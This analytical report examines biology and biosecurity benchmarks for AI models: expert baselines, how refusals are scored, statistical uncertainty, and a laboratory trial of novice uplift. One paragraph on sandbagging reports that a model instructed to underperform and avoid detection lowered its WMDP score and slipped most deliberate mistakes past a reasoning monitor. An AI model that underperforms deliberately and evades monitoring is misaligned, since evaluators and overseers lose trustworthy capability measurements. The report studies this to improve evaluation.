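Scientists find more errors when they have more time and can look things up. FutureHouse allowed its participants any tool except AI chat programs. OpenAI reports the number and qualifications of the scientists who took its two open-ended tests, but not how long they had or what they could look up. It is therefore unclear whether limited time or access to references lowered the human score of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench.

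SecureBio gave experts questions in their own specialities, while the models answered every question. This favoured the experts, which makes the models' lead more impressive. A virologist who works on influenza may know little about growing a different virus, and would presumably have scored lower on the whole test. TroubleshootingBench also covers several fields, from virology to protein engineering. If its 12 experts answered questions outside their own fields, some of the models' advantage may come from broader knowledge rather than better troubleshooting.

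Breadth is an advantage for a research assistant, since scientists often need help with techniques from other fields. But it doesn't mean a model would outperform the specialist who would otherwise give the advice. Testing that requires giving each question to people who regularly use the technique.

The images seem to have made little difference to the virologists' scores, which averaged 22.1% on the original set and 21.1% on the text-only questions in the July 2026 version. The Beam report tested its models only on the text-only questions, while Astra's score includes questions with images, so the almost equal scores of Astra and GLM-5.2 come from different sets of questions.

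Developers have not always published human scores to compare with those of models. Neither Meta's protocol test, the BioProtocol Proxy, nor *LabCompiler*'s repair test comes with one. Meta built the BioProtocol Proxy around procedures for 15 low-risk organisms that resemble more dangerous ones. Its 400 multiple-choice questions ask for the next step, the right order or a missing step. Four models scored between 43.6% and 51.0%, but without experts' scores it is hard to say whether 50% is poor or excellent.

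*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found a similar problem in how three developers reported VCT. The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while the reports on o3 and Claude Opus 4 gave the baseline but no confidence intervals. The tests differed too, because the Gemini and o3 results came from an early variant with slightly different questions. OpenAI reported that its virology set had 350 questions in August 2026 and 322 in September, with the same 31% threshold. If the questions changed, small score differences between the two cards may have nothing to do with the models.

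### Why ProtocolQA Open-Ended stays low

OpenAI's models have made little visible progress on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. In August 2026, OpenAI reported 44.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the better of its two updated models. GPT-6 Sol scored 44.4% a month later, and Astra scored slightly lower than both.

This is surprising because the ProtocolQA questions should be the easiest of the four sets. They concern common published protocols with obvious errors, and experts did much better on them (a threshold of 54%) than on TroubleshootingBench (36.4%). Astra scored lower on ProtocolQA (41.4%) than on TroubleshootingBench (48.4%). Different scientists took the two tests, which could explain part of the experts' gap but not Astra's.

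No single study has tested one model on ProtocolQA both with and without answer options, but two separate results for GPT-5.6 Sol allow a rough comparison. The model scored 83% with answer options in *LabCompiler* and 44.1% without them in OpenAI's test, a difference of about 39 points. Both tests probably used the same 108 questions. The versions of the model may differ slightly, because OpenAI updated it in August but kept the July version in some of its products.

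Guessing alone cannot explain a gap of this size. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol could always rule out two of four options before guessing, it would have to know 66% of the answers to score 83%. The remaining gap of about 22 points may come from recognising the right option or from strict marking of free-text answers.

Strict marking would affect the scientists' scores too, but only if the same grader marked their answers by the same rules. OpenAI does not say who marked the scientists' answers. If human reviewers gave the scientists credit for sensible alternatives while a model grader accepted only the reference answer from the models, the 54% threshold would be too high for a fair comparison. OpenAI could check this by mixing the two sets of answers and having biologists mark them all without knowing which were which.

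Second-hand figures for two xAI models are much higher: 87.0% for Grok 4.5 and 79.6% for Grok 4.6. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and its card for Grok 4.6 both have separate sections for a multiple-choice LAB-Bench test and for ProtocolQA Open-Ended, so a figure labelled only "ProtocolQA" could belong to either test. As multiple-choice scores, both would be close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 83%. As open-ended scores, they would be about twice Astra's, and differences in grading or prompts would be a more likely explanation than a sudden lead in biology. GPT-5.6 Sol's two results differ by 39 points, which shows how much scores can vary for a model with the same knowledge.

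A difference of about seven points between two models on 108 questions could be due to chance, so the lower figure for Grok 4.6 also should not be read as a decline.

### Whether models have passed the 79% baseline

Two published accounts seem to disagree about whether models have caught up with people on the multiple-choice version. Ho and Berg judged LAB-Bench as a whole to be largely saturated by June 2025, but in May 2026 Meta reported that its four open-weight models scored below the expert baseline on every LAB-Bench task it ran except one that involves finding facts in scientific papers.

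These findings are compatible because Meta tested Code World Model and three other open-weight models from 2025, not the strongest closed models. Meta also lists 82 ProtocolQA questions, which suggests that it used a different selection of questions.

When a model's ability is close to the human baseline, chance can decide whether it scores above or below it. LLM Stats lists Grok-4.1 Thinking at 79.0%, equal to the human score. A model with a true ability of 79% will usually score between 71% and 87% on 108 questions, so two properly run evaluations could disagree about whether it reaches the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is consistent with a true ability anywhere from about 76% to 90%. The best models have roughly matched people on this form of the test, but it has too few questions to show that they have overtaken them.

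### How refusals change the result

A model's refusal to answer a question doesn't show that it couldn't have answered correctly. This is a particular problem for risk assessments because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so models are often most likely to refuse the questions that matter most.

Evaluators can handle a refusal in three ways. They can count it as wrong, leave the question out, or count it as right. If a model answers *c* of *N* questions correctly and refuses *r*, the three scores are

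*c*/*N*, *c*/(*N* − *r*) and (*c* + *r*)/*N*.

OpenAI publishes the figures in the first and last columns below. The middle column is calculated from them, assuming that refused questions received no marks in the first column.

| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
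| VCT, with images | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Gryphon set | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |

The way refusals are counted affects every score but reverses only one result. On the Gryphon set, Astra is 17 points below the experts if refusals count as wrong and 10 points above them if they count as right. Three earlier models showed the same reversal in March.

This result is based on only 60 questions. Astra's two scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 6 wrong answers, and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. The experts' consensus answers were correct on 48 questions. To match them, Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 questions it refused or answered incompletely right.

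If Astra had guessed at random among the four options on the 16 questions it refused, it would have got about 4 right and finished on 70%. If it had done as well on them as on the questions it answered, it would have got about 14 right and finished on 86%. The second assumption seems closer to the truth, since there is no obvious reason for questions about more dangerous procedures to be much harder. But the refused questions could easily be the more specialised ones, and nobody can tell from these scores.

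Counting refusals as correct gives an upper bound, which helps developers avoid underestimating risk. But it measures progress poorly, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI warns that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes most of the large jumps in reported scores to safety training rather than greater ability. In August, the higher of two adjusted scores on the Gryphon set was 82.97%, for GPT-5.6 Luna. Astra's 90% is therefore weak evidence of greater knowledge.

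SecureBio prefers to leave refused questions out of its scores. It measured an early version of Astra at 57.8% on VCT and 65.9% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The VCT figure is close to the 60.2% calculated above from OpenAI's results, which is some evidence that the two groups measured the same thing. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as Astra on the pathogen test, at 66.5%.

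The Beam report uses a different scoring rule. On VCT and the pathogen and molecular biology tests, it counts any answer that doesn't match the reference as wrong, including a refusal. Beam's 61% on the pathogen test is therefore not directly comparable with Astra's 65.9%, and a few refusals by Beam could account for some or all of the gap. The rule matters less for models that seldom refuse. On World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of difficult research problems, Beam declined about 5% of the time, and excluding those questions raised its score only from 37.9% to 39.8%.

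Testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse, would be simpler. OpenAI already reports results from such a version on some tests for its higher "Critical" level of risk. Running it on the Gryphon set would replace the range from 63% to 90% with a single score. Some uncertainty would remain because the two versions might differ in knowledge, but far less than there is now.

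A model could in principle give wrong answers on purpose, known as sandbagging, which is harder to see than a refusal. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, the test of hazardous facts, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, so this does not suggest that it held back on the protocol tests, but evaluators would have trouble noticing if a model did.

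OpenAI is considering whether to retire the Gryphon set and TroubleshootingBench because they may be close to saturation. This makes sense for the Gryphon set, where Astra made only six ordinary mistakes. It is harder to understand for TroubleshootingBench, where Astra answered about half of the questions correctly and refused another 15%. OpenAI may think that many of the remaining reference answers are disputable, or it may mean that every recent model passes the threshold, so the test no longer affects how they are classified.

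### How much of the difference could be chance

Each test is a sample of the questions that its writers could have asked. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* independent questions has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error for a score near 50% on the 108 questions of ProtocolQA Open-Ended is 4.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±9 points. Astra's 41.4% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 32% to 51%, and GPT-6 Sol's 44.4% with 35% to 54%. Astra's interval falls short of the 54% threshold, and GPT-6 Sol's barely reaches it. The three-point difference between the two models is too small to show that either is more accurate.

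On VCT, the same calculation for Astra gives an interval of about 50% to 61%, far above the 31% threshold. Beam's interval on the 100 questions of the pathogen test is 51% to 71%, against 31% for experts. Chance in the selection of questions can't plausibly explain gaps this large, so any doubts about these results have to be about whether the comparison is fair.

Asking a model the same questions several times doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. The Beam report pools three attempts at each of the 107 text-only VCT questions, which gives 321 answers. Treating these as independent would suggest an error of ±5.5 points for Beam's 52%, but the error from the choice of questions is still about ±9.5, because a model that lacks a fact will usually lack it on all three attempts. GLM-5.2's 4.4-point lead over Beam therefore doesn't reliably rank the two models. Meta's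 intervals combine the variation between questions with the variation between attempts, and a reader can't separate the two.

On TroubleshootingBench, with its three questions on each protocol, the error is larger than this formula gives. If *ρ* is the correlation between answers about the same protocol, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + 2*ρ*).

If the three answers are uncorrelated, Astra's score of 48.4% has an interval of about 41% to 56%. A correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess, widens the interval to between 39% and 58%. If the three answers were always all right or all wrong, the interval would be 35% to 62%, which includes the 36.4% threshold. Complete correlation is very unlikely, so Astra probably passed the threshold. GPT-6 Luna scored 38.6%, only two points above the threshold, and might not have passed with a different set of protocols.

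The threshold is an estimate, and 12 people are too few to locate an 80th percentile accurately. If OpenAI picked its experts at random from all suitable scientists, there is a 7% chance that all 12 would score below the true 80th percentile (0.8¹²), and about a 91% chance that the true value lies between the group's sixth-best and best scores. If the scores were widely spread, that range could easily be 20 points or more. The median would be easier to estimate from so few people, and publishing it beside the 80th percentile would show how far the typical expert was from the threshold.

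The experts in OpenAI's studies were qualified people who were willing to take the test, not a random sample. Scientists who are busy running a lab may be less willing, and they may also be better at troubleshooting. Adding participants doesn't reduce this kind of selection bias, and confidence intervals don't account for it. Meta's report gives the experts' scores on SecureBio's tests an error of "±0.0", presumably because it treats them as fixed reference values, but they are as uncertain as the other scores in the table.

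When a model and the experts answer the same questions, the selection of questions adds less error to the gap between their scores than it first appears to, because a difficult selection lowers both scores. Suppose a scientist answers 58 of the 108 ProtocolQA questions correctly and a model answers 45, a gap of 12 percentage points. If the scientist alone is right on 23 questions and the model alone is right on 10, the gap has an error of about ±10 points and is probably real. If those numbers are 33 and 20, the error is ±13 points and the gap could be due to chance. The total scores are the same in both cases, so calculating the error requires each side's result on every question.

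Results by question would also show whether models fail on the questions that scientists find hard or on ones that nearly every scientist gets right. The first pattern would suggest that some questions are unclear or have poor reference answers, and the second that models lack something ordinary laboratory training provides.

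## Comparison with tests of hazardous-fact recall

Evaluators turned to protocol questions partly because a high score on WMDP-Bio, the usual test of hazardous-fact recall, does not show that a model can apply what it knows. Protocol questions are an improvement only if they measure something that WMDP-Bio misses. Otherwise, evaluators could get much the same information from a test that is easier to write and mark.

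If protocol tests and recall tests rank models differently, that would be one sign that they measure different abilities, especially if models that do well on one protocol test also do well on others. Another sign would be that protocol scores follow a model's general ability less closely than recall scores do. The most convincing evidence would be that protocol scores better predict how much a model helps people in a laboratory. Nobody has compared the tests in that way, but published scores give some evidence on rankings and general ability.

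### A study of 27 models

The broadest comparison of biology tests is Lennart Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025). Justen gave eight tests to 27 models from the major AI companies, which spanned about three years of progress. The tests included WMDP-Bio, ProtocolQA, the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and the biology questions from two general exams, MMLU and GPQA.

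The best score on the virology questions rose more than fourfold over the period, and OpenAI's o3 did about twice as well as the virologists. The best ProtocolQA score more than doubled, but Justen did not report that models had overtaken experts on it. WMDP-Bio, MMLU's biology questions and PubMedQA (questions on medical research papers) all showed signs of saturation. These results are out of date, since every model in the study is from early 2025 or before.

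The different growth rates are weak evidence that the tests measure different things. Random guessing on WMDP-Bio's four-option questions gives 25%, so a score there can hardly quadruple, whereas a score of 10% on a test where guessing rarely works can quadruple and still be only 40%.

### Distance from the expert score

Saying that a model did "twice as well as experts" has a similar problem. It is impossible on ProtocolQA, where the experts scored 79%. Justen therefore also reported a normalised score,

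(model − expert) / (1 − expert),

which is 0 for a model that equals the experts and 1 for a perfect score. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a frontier model that scored 43.8% on a troubleshooting test where experts scored 22.1%. That is almost exactly double, but the normalised score is only 0.28, because the model had covered just over a quarter of the distance between the experts and full marks.

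xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives one model's results on all three of the tests that matter most here:

- WMDP-Bio: (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77
- VCT: (0.54 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.41
- ProtocolQA: (0.79 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) = 0

The normalised score depends heavily on who the experts were, so it is weak evidence that the model has nearly mastered recall but is only level with scientists at fixing protocols. If the people who took WMDP-Bio had scored 80% instead of 61%, Grok 4.20's normalised score would be 0.55. xAI warns that the published baselines probably underestimate experts with experience in the exact area of a question.

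Normalising also magnifies chance differences on tests where the experts scored highly. Each percentage point on ProtocolQA changes the normalised score by almost 0.05, about four times as much as a point on VCT. On 108 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 79% could easily get a normalised score between −0.38 and 0.38. The formula shows how much room is left above the experts on each test, but it cannot show which test better measures laboratory skill.

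### Newer scores on the same tests

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) report WMDP-Bio beside tests of troubleshooting. With the company's later reports, they give a run of results up to July 2026.

| Model | Published | WMDP-Bio | ProtocolQA | VCT | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | | 61% | 79% | 22% | 38% |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 87% | 76% | 60% | 47% |
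| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 85.2% | not given | 54.5% | 39.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 87% | 79% | 61% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 91% | 79% | 54% | not given |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 90.9% | 87.0% (open-ended) | 65.5% | not given |

The VCT column mixes two versions of the test. The 2025 scores are for text-only questions, and the later ones probably include images, since Grok 4's score is 55% in the April 2026 card, down from 60%. Grok 4.20's 54% is therefore not a real decline from Grok 4's earlier 60%.

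Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. xAI describes the task as naming the single most important mistake in a protocol, not fixing the procedure, so its questions or marking rules may differ from OpenAI's. Grok 4.5 scored 71.1% on the practical multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, which also cover DNA sequences and cloning.

All five WMDP-Bio scores are between 85% and 91%. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the much weaker Llama 4 Maverick also scores 86.4%, practically the same as Grok 4. The troubleshooting tests clearly distinguish between these two models. Llama scored 27.3% on the text-only virology questions and 15.9% on BioLP-bench, while Grok 4 scored 60% and 47%. The companies ran the tests separately, and their graders for BioLP-bench may differ, but that is unlikely to account for gaps this large.

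Protocol-error and laboratory-practice benchmarks are more useful than WMDP-Bio for tracking progress because WMDP-Bio is nearly saturated and they can still separate models that it cannot. This doesn't yet show that they measure practical competence, since almost any harder test would also separate those models.

### Ivanov's puzzle

If protocol tests measure a common skill, they should give roughly similar results for the same models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored nearly the same on ProtocolQA but far apart on BioLP-bench, so Ivanov, who created BioLP-bench, concluded that these tests might not measure what people think they do.

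One reply was that BioLP-bench may be harder than ProtocolQA. OpenAI's o1-preview did about as well as the human experts on each test, and both scored roughly twice as high on ProtocolQA. Ivanov accepted that these results were consistent, but said they were not the ones he had in mind. He also doubted that the two groups of experts were comparable, because he could afford only graduate students, while FutureHouse had used scientists with PhDs.

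The reply can be checked using odds (the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones). If two tests measure the same ability and one is merely harder, a standard statistical model of test scores predicts that everyone's odds will be lower on the harder test by about the same factor. The last column repeats the calculation after removing the marks expected from blind guessing among four options on ProtocolQA.

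| Test taker | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench | Fall in odds | Fall in odds without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 7.1% | 12.1 times | 5.8 times |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 17% | 5.5 times | 2.9 times |
| o1-preview | 81% | 36% | 7.6 times | 5.2 times |
| Human experts | 79% | 38% | 6.1 times | 4.2 times |

The reply explains the results for o1-preview and the experts fairly well. It doesn't explain Ivanov's pair, since Claude's odds fell about twice as far as GPT-4o's with or without the correction. If the only difference were that BioLP-bench is harder, by the same amount for both models, GPT-4o would have scored about 9% on it instead of 17%.

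It is less clear whether Claude or GPT-4o is the outlier. Before the correction, Claude looks unusually bad at BioLP-bench. Afterwards, Claude is close to o1-preview, and GPT-4o looks unusually good. Four test takers are too few to settle this, and neither result shows whether the cause is biology, the free-text format or the grader.

xAI's models show the same inconsistency. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, xAI reported no change on WMDP-Bio, a three-point rise on ProtocolQA and a ten-point fall on BioLP-bench. The rise amounts to about three questions and could easily be chance. The fall probably isn't, because Meta's 95% intervals on BioLP-bench are only about ±3 points, although a new grader or a change in how the model words its answers could have caused it. A test on which a newer model can lose ten points without losing any measured knowledge is sensitive to something besides recall, but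 that may not be laboratory skill.

### Rankings of the same four models

Meta ran all its tests on the same four models, which avoids the problem of comparing results from different companies.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | VCT, text only | Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | BioLP-bench | BioProtocol Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 40.7% | 47.4% | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 27.3% | 41.8% | 15.9% | 46.0% |
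| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 25.7% | 38.5% | 12.5% | 51.0% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 23.8% | 32.7% | 17.7% | 43.6% |

SecureBio's two troubleshooting tests and its pathogen test all rank the four models in the same order. WMDP-Bio gives the same order except that Llama scores 0.1 points above gpt-oss, which is effectively a tie. Based on only these four models, SecureBio's tests seem to rank models much as a recall test does, though they separate the top two far better.

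Code World Model scored five points lower than Qwen3-Coder on WMDP-Bio but five points higher on BioLP-bench, and the two models' 95% intervals do not overlap on either test. This is the clearest sign in these results that finding a fatal error in a protocol takes more than recalling facts.

Beyond factual recall, BioLP-bench may test general reasoning rather than anything specific to laboratories. Meta ran gpt-oss at its high reasoning setting, and Code World Model is also built to reason before it answers. The other two models have no reasoning setting in Meta's report, and they scored lowest on BioLP-bench. A longer chain of reasoning should help a model check each step of a protocol against the others, but it adds little on a question about a single fact.

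The two protocol tests also rank the models differently. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two tests rank models identically and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. For these four models, it is −0.4 between BioLP-bench and the BioProtocol Proxy, compared with 0.8 between WMDP-Bio and the virology test. With so few models, and with overlapping intervals on the BioProtocol Proxy, a correlation of −0.4 is compatible with almost any true relationship, but it does not support the idea of a common protocol skill.

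Among the 13 open-weight models in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam came first on the pathogen test and eighth on the molecular biology test. These rankings can mislead because the top five models on the pathogen test were within one percentage point of each other. A different choice of questions could have moved Beam several places.

### The influence of general ability

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, whatever the subject. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks, found an equivalent figure of 79.4%.

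WMDP-Bio fits this pattern. *Safetywashing* (2024) found a correlation of 87.5% between accuracy on its questions and a measure of general capability. (The published figure is negative because the study counted lower accuracy as better.) Accuracy had a correlation of 91.1% with the computing power used in training, so in 2024 a developer could have predicted a model's WMDP-Bio score fairly well from that alone.

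There seems to be no comparable figure for ProtocolQA or BioLP-bench, and no published factor analysis of biology tests. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) shows how such an analysis might work, using tests of models' understanding of the physical world. It found that roughly half of the agreement between those tests came from general capability. After the analysis removed general capability, some pairs of tests that had seemed closely related had little in common.

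The usual tool for this is a partial correlation. If two tests have a correlation of *a* with each other, and correlations of *b* and *c* with general ability, the correlation that remains after removing general ability is

(*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)).

Suppose WMDP-Bio correlates at 0.875 with general ability, a protocol test correlates at 0.80 with general ability, and the two tests correlate at 0.70 with each other. Their partial correlation, controlling for general ability, is zero, so general ability would explain all of their agreement. Now suppose two protocol tests each correlate at 0.80 with general ability and at 0.80 with each other. Their partial correlation is 0.44, so they would share something that general ability does not explain. These correlations between tests are invented, but a result like the second would be good evidence for a distinct protocol skill.

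The argument depends on the protocol tests agreeing with each other. A weak correlation with general ability proves little by itself, because a test with many wrong reference answers would also correlate weakly. Justen's scores would be a reasonable place to start, but they include only one test of protocol errors, and the 27 models are not independent cases because they come from a handful of companies.

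Even a clear statistical pattern among benchmark scores would not show that protocol scores predict anything useful. *One Capability or Many?* found that, for economic benchmarks, tests of how scores relate to each other and tests of what they predict gave conflicting results. In biology, the outcome that matters is success in the laboratory. Showing which written test predicts it best would require laboratory results for many models, so a randomised laboratory trial of one or two is not enough.

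A small study by Reflection, Beam's developer, shows why a few models are not enough to establish which kind of test is the better predictor. Twenty people without scientific training used either Beam or Kimi K3 to write a plan for hazardous virology work, with no laboratory stage. The mean score was 6.6 in the Kimi K3 group and 0.4 in the Beam group, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. Without that person, the two groups would have been nearly level. The result is therefore weak evidence that general biology tests predict better, even though Kimi K3 had also done better on the molecular biology test and Beam had been slightly ahead on the virology and pathogen tests.

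### Diagnosis or a longer route to a fact

Supporters of protocol tests can argue that these tests require a model to do more than recall facts. To explain extra bands on a PCR gel, for example, it has to read the protocol, notice that an annealing temperature of 45 °C is too low for the primers, and connect this to the extra bands. Researchers and novices need the same kind of help in the laboratory. Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about real risk than either WMDP or LAB-Bench, because its writers aimed to capture practical knowledge relevant to making pathogens.

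Sceptics can reply that many of these questions are just longer recall tests. Suppliers of PCR kits publish troubleshooting tables that pair problems such as "extra bands" with fixes such as "raise the annealing temperature". A model that has memorised such a table can answer without reasoning from the effect to its cause. ProtocolQA's source protocols are also published, which is one reason Ho and Berg rate it below VCT.

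Giving models the missing information is one way to separate the two accounts. If they fail mainly because they lack facts, access to references should help a lot. Meta reported that a search tool dramatically raised scores on LitQA, a LAB-Bench task about findings in particular papers. But searching BioProBench's protocols barely improved an agent's score on LAB-Bench's protocol questions. This suggests that a lack of facts is not the main reason models fail at protocol questions, although a collection of protocols may not contain the explanations that a textbook would.

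A more direct check would pair each protocol question with a plain question about the fact behind it. Suppose a model knows the relevant fact for 90 of 100 protocol questions but solves only 60 of those 90. The other 30 would be failures to apply knowledge, which the recall questions miss. If it solved 87 of the 90, the protocol test would add very little. Evaluators could also give the model only the symptom, without the protocol. A model that still answered correctly would be relying on the usual remedy for that symptom rather than diagnosing the specific experiment.

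### Harder tests and more valid ones

It's easy to make a test harder without making it more relevant. For example, a test writer could ask what year a company first sold a particular PCR enzyme. Few models or scientists would know, so scores would be low, but the answer would not help anyone with a failed experiment. Protocol tests are often recommended because models have more room to improve on them, but this only shows that the tests are difficult.

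Scores on Meta's BioKnowledge Proxy, a test of practical laboratory knowledge, depend heavily on question format. One version has 200 questions with a single correct option, and the other has 100 questions with several correct options. The four models scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on the first version and between 28.7% and 42.2% on the second. Every model scored at least 31 percentage points lower on the second version, but the models ranked in the same order. The second version leaves much more room for improvement, but there is no sign that it measures a different ability.

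VCT uses the same kind of marking, so part of its difficulty probably also comes from the format. That difficulty is still useful, because a saturated test cannot detect progress, however relevant its questions are. But a low score on VCT is not in itself evidence that VCT is closer to laboratory work than WMDP-Bio is.

Validity also depends on what an evaluator wants to know. Li and colleagues wrote WMDP's questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, so the subject is relevant to misuse even though the task is only recall. ProtocolQA sets a more practical task, but on harmless subjects. xAI uses WMDP-Bio and VCT as tests for its safety thresholds, and treats the LAB-Bench and ProtocolQA questions only as signs of general scientific competence that might trigger a review. A company that wants a research assistant could reasonably give LAB-Bench and ProtocolQA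 priority instead.

Justen suggests another kind of test, in which models predict the results of unpublished experiments. For protocols, scientists could run the yeast PCR at several annealing temperatures, including some near the limit of what works, and ask a model which gels will have a single clean band. The questions would vary in difficulty, but the answers would come from the gels rather than from a test writer's opinion of what should go wrong.

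## What laboratory experiments show about practical competence

A written test can show that a model names the right cause of a blank gel, but not whether a beginner who asks the model for help gets a band. To find that out, researchers have to put people in a laboratory, give some of them a model, and compare what they produce.

The largest study of this kind is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the trial behind Active Site's remark about a gap between benchmarks and the wet lab. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks, about half with language models and half with only the internet. The models made no detectable difference to the main result, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a fairly large effect.

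### A trial with 153 beginners

The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. Hong and colleagues then randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the model group, which could use both the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The researchers chose these companies because their models led on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and a set of cloning questions. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off.

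The five tasks were pipetting accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA into plasmids (small circles of DNA), producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce on its own, and measuring an amount of RNA. Growing cells, assembling plasmids and producing the virus formed the "core sequence", which models the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Completing it meant succeeding at all three tasks, but they were separate exercises rather than stages of one project. A person who failed to assemble the plasmids received ready-made ones for the virus task.

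Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as time allowed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

### Why nine completions settle so little

Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models either cutting a beginner's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

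The interval is wide because its width depends mostly on the number of successes. If *a* of *n* people succeed in one group and *b* of *m* in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*).

With 4 successes out of 77 in the model group and 5 out of 76 in the comparison group, the standard error of the log risk ratio is 0.65, almost entirely because the success counts are so small. The true ratio could plausibly be up to about 3.6 times higher or lower than observed. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher success rate.

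Hong and colleagues had expected many more completions, planning for 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group, or about 14 and 31 people. At those rates the range would have been a factor of 1.7 in each direction instead of 3.6. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) predicted lower rates, 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group, but they also expected models to more than double the success rate.

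Most of the shortfall came from cloning, where 18% of the internet group succeeded against an assumed 58.5%, and virus production, where 12% succeeded against an assumed 42%. In cell culture, 55% succeeded, close to the assumed 53%, yet Hong and colleagues describe this rate as much higher than anticipated. They had regarded the task as difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

With so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Reliably detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people in each group, according to the formula used to plan the trial.

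A few able participants also strongly influenced the result. People could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed the core sequence. If success at those two tasks were independent, only 2 or 3% of each group would have managed both. The actual rates were two to three times as high, which suggests that the same people tended to do well across tasks. Random assignment balances such people between large groups, but with nine completions, one or two more of them in either group could determine which group had the higher completion rate.

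### Results for the separate tasks

More people completed the individual tasks, so those results are more informative, at least for pipetting and cell culture.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
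| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The best evidence of a benefit is in cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded, a statistically significant difference. This difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If models had no effect on any of four independent tasks, at least one comparison would still look significant about 19% of the time.

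After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. It accounted for differences in people's skill and used results from the other tasks to refine the estimate for each one. They estimated that AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. There was about a one-in-seven chance that AI models did not help at all. If 12% of beginners would succeed at a task unaided, a ratio of 1.42 would raise that to 17%.

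This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the analysis was not planned in advance, and "typical" means typical of five tasks that one team chose. The upper limit may be more useful than the central value, because it shows that a very large effect is unlikely for these models and users. For comparison, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

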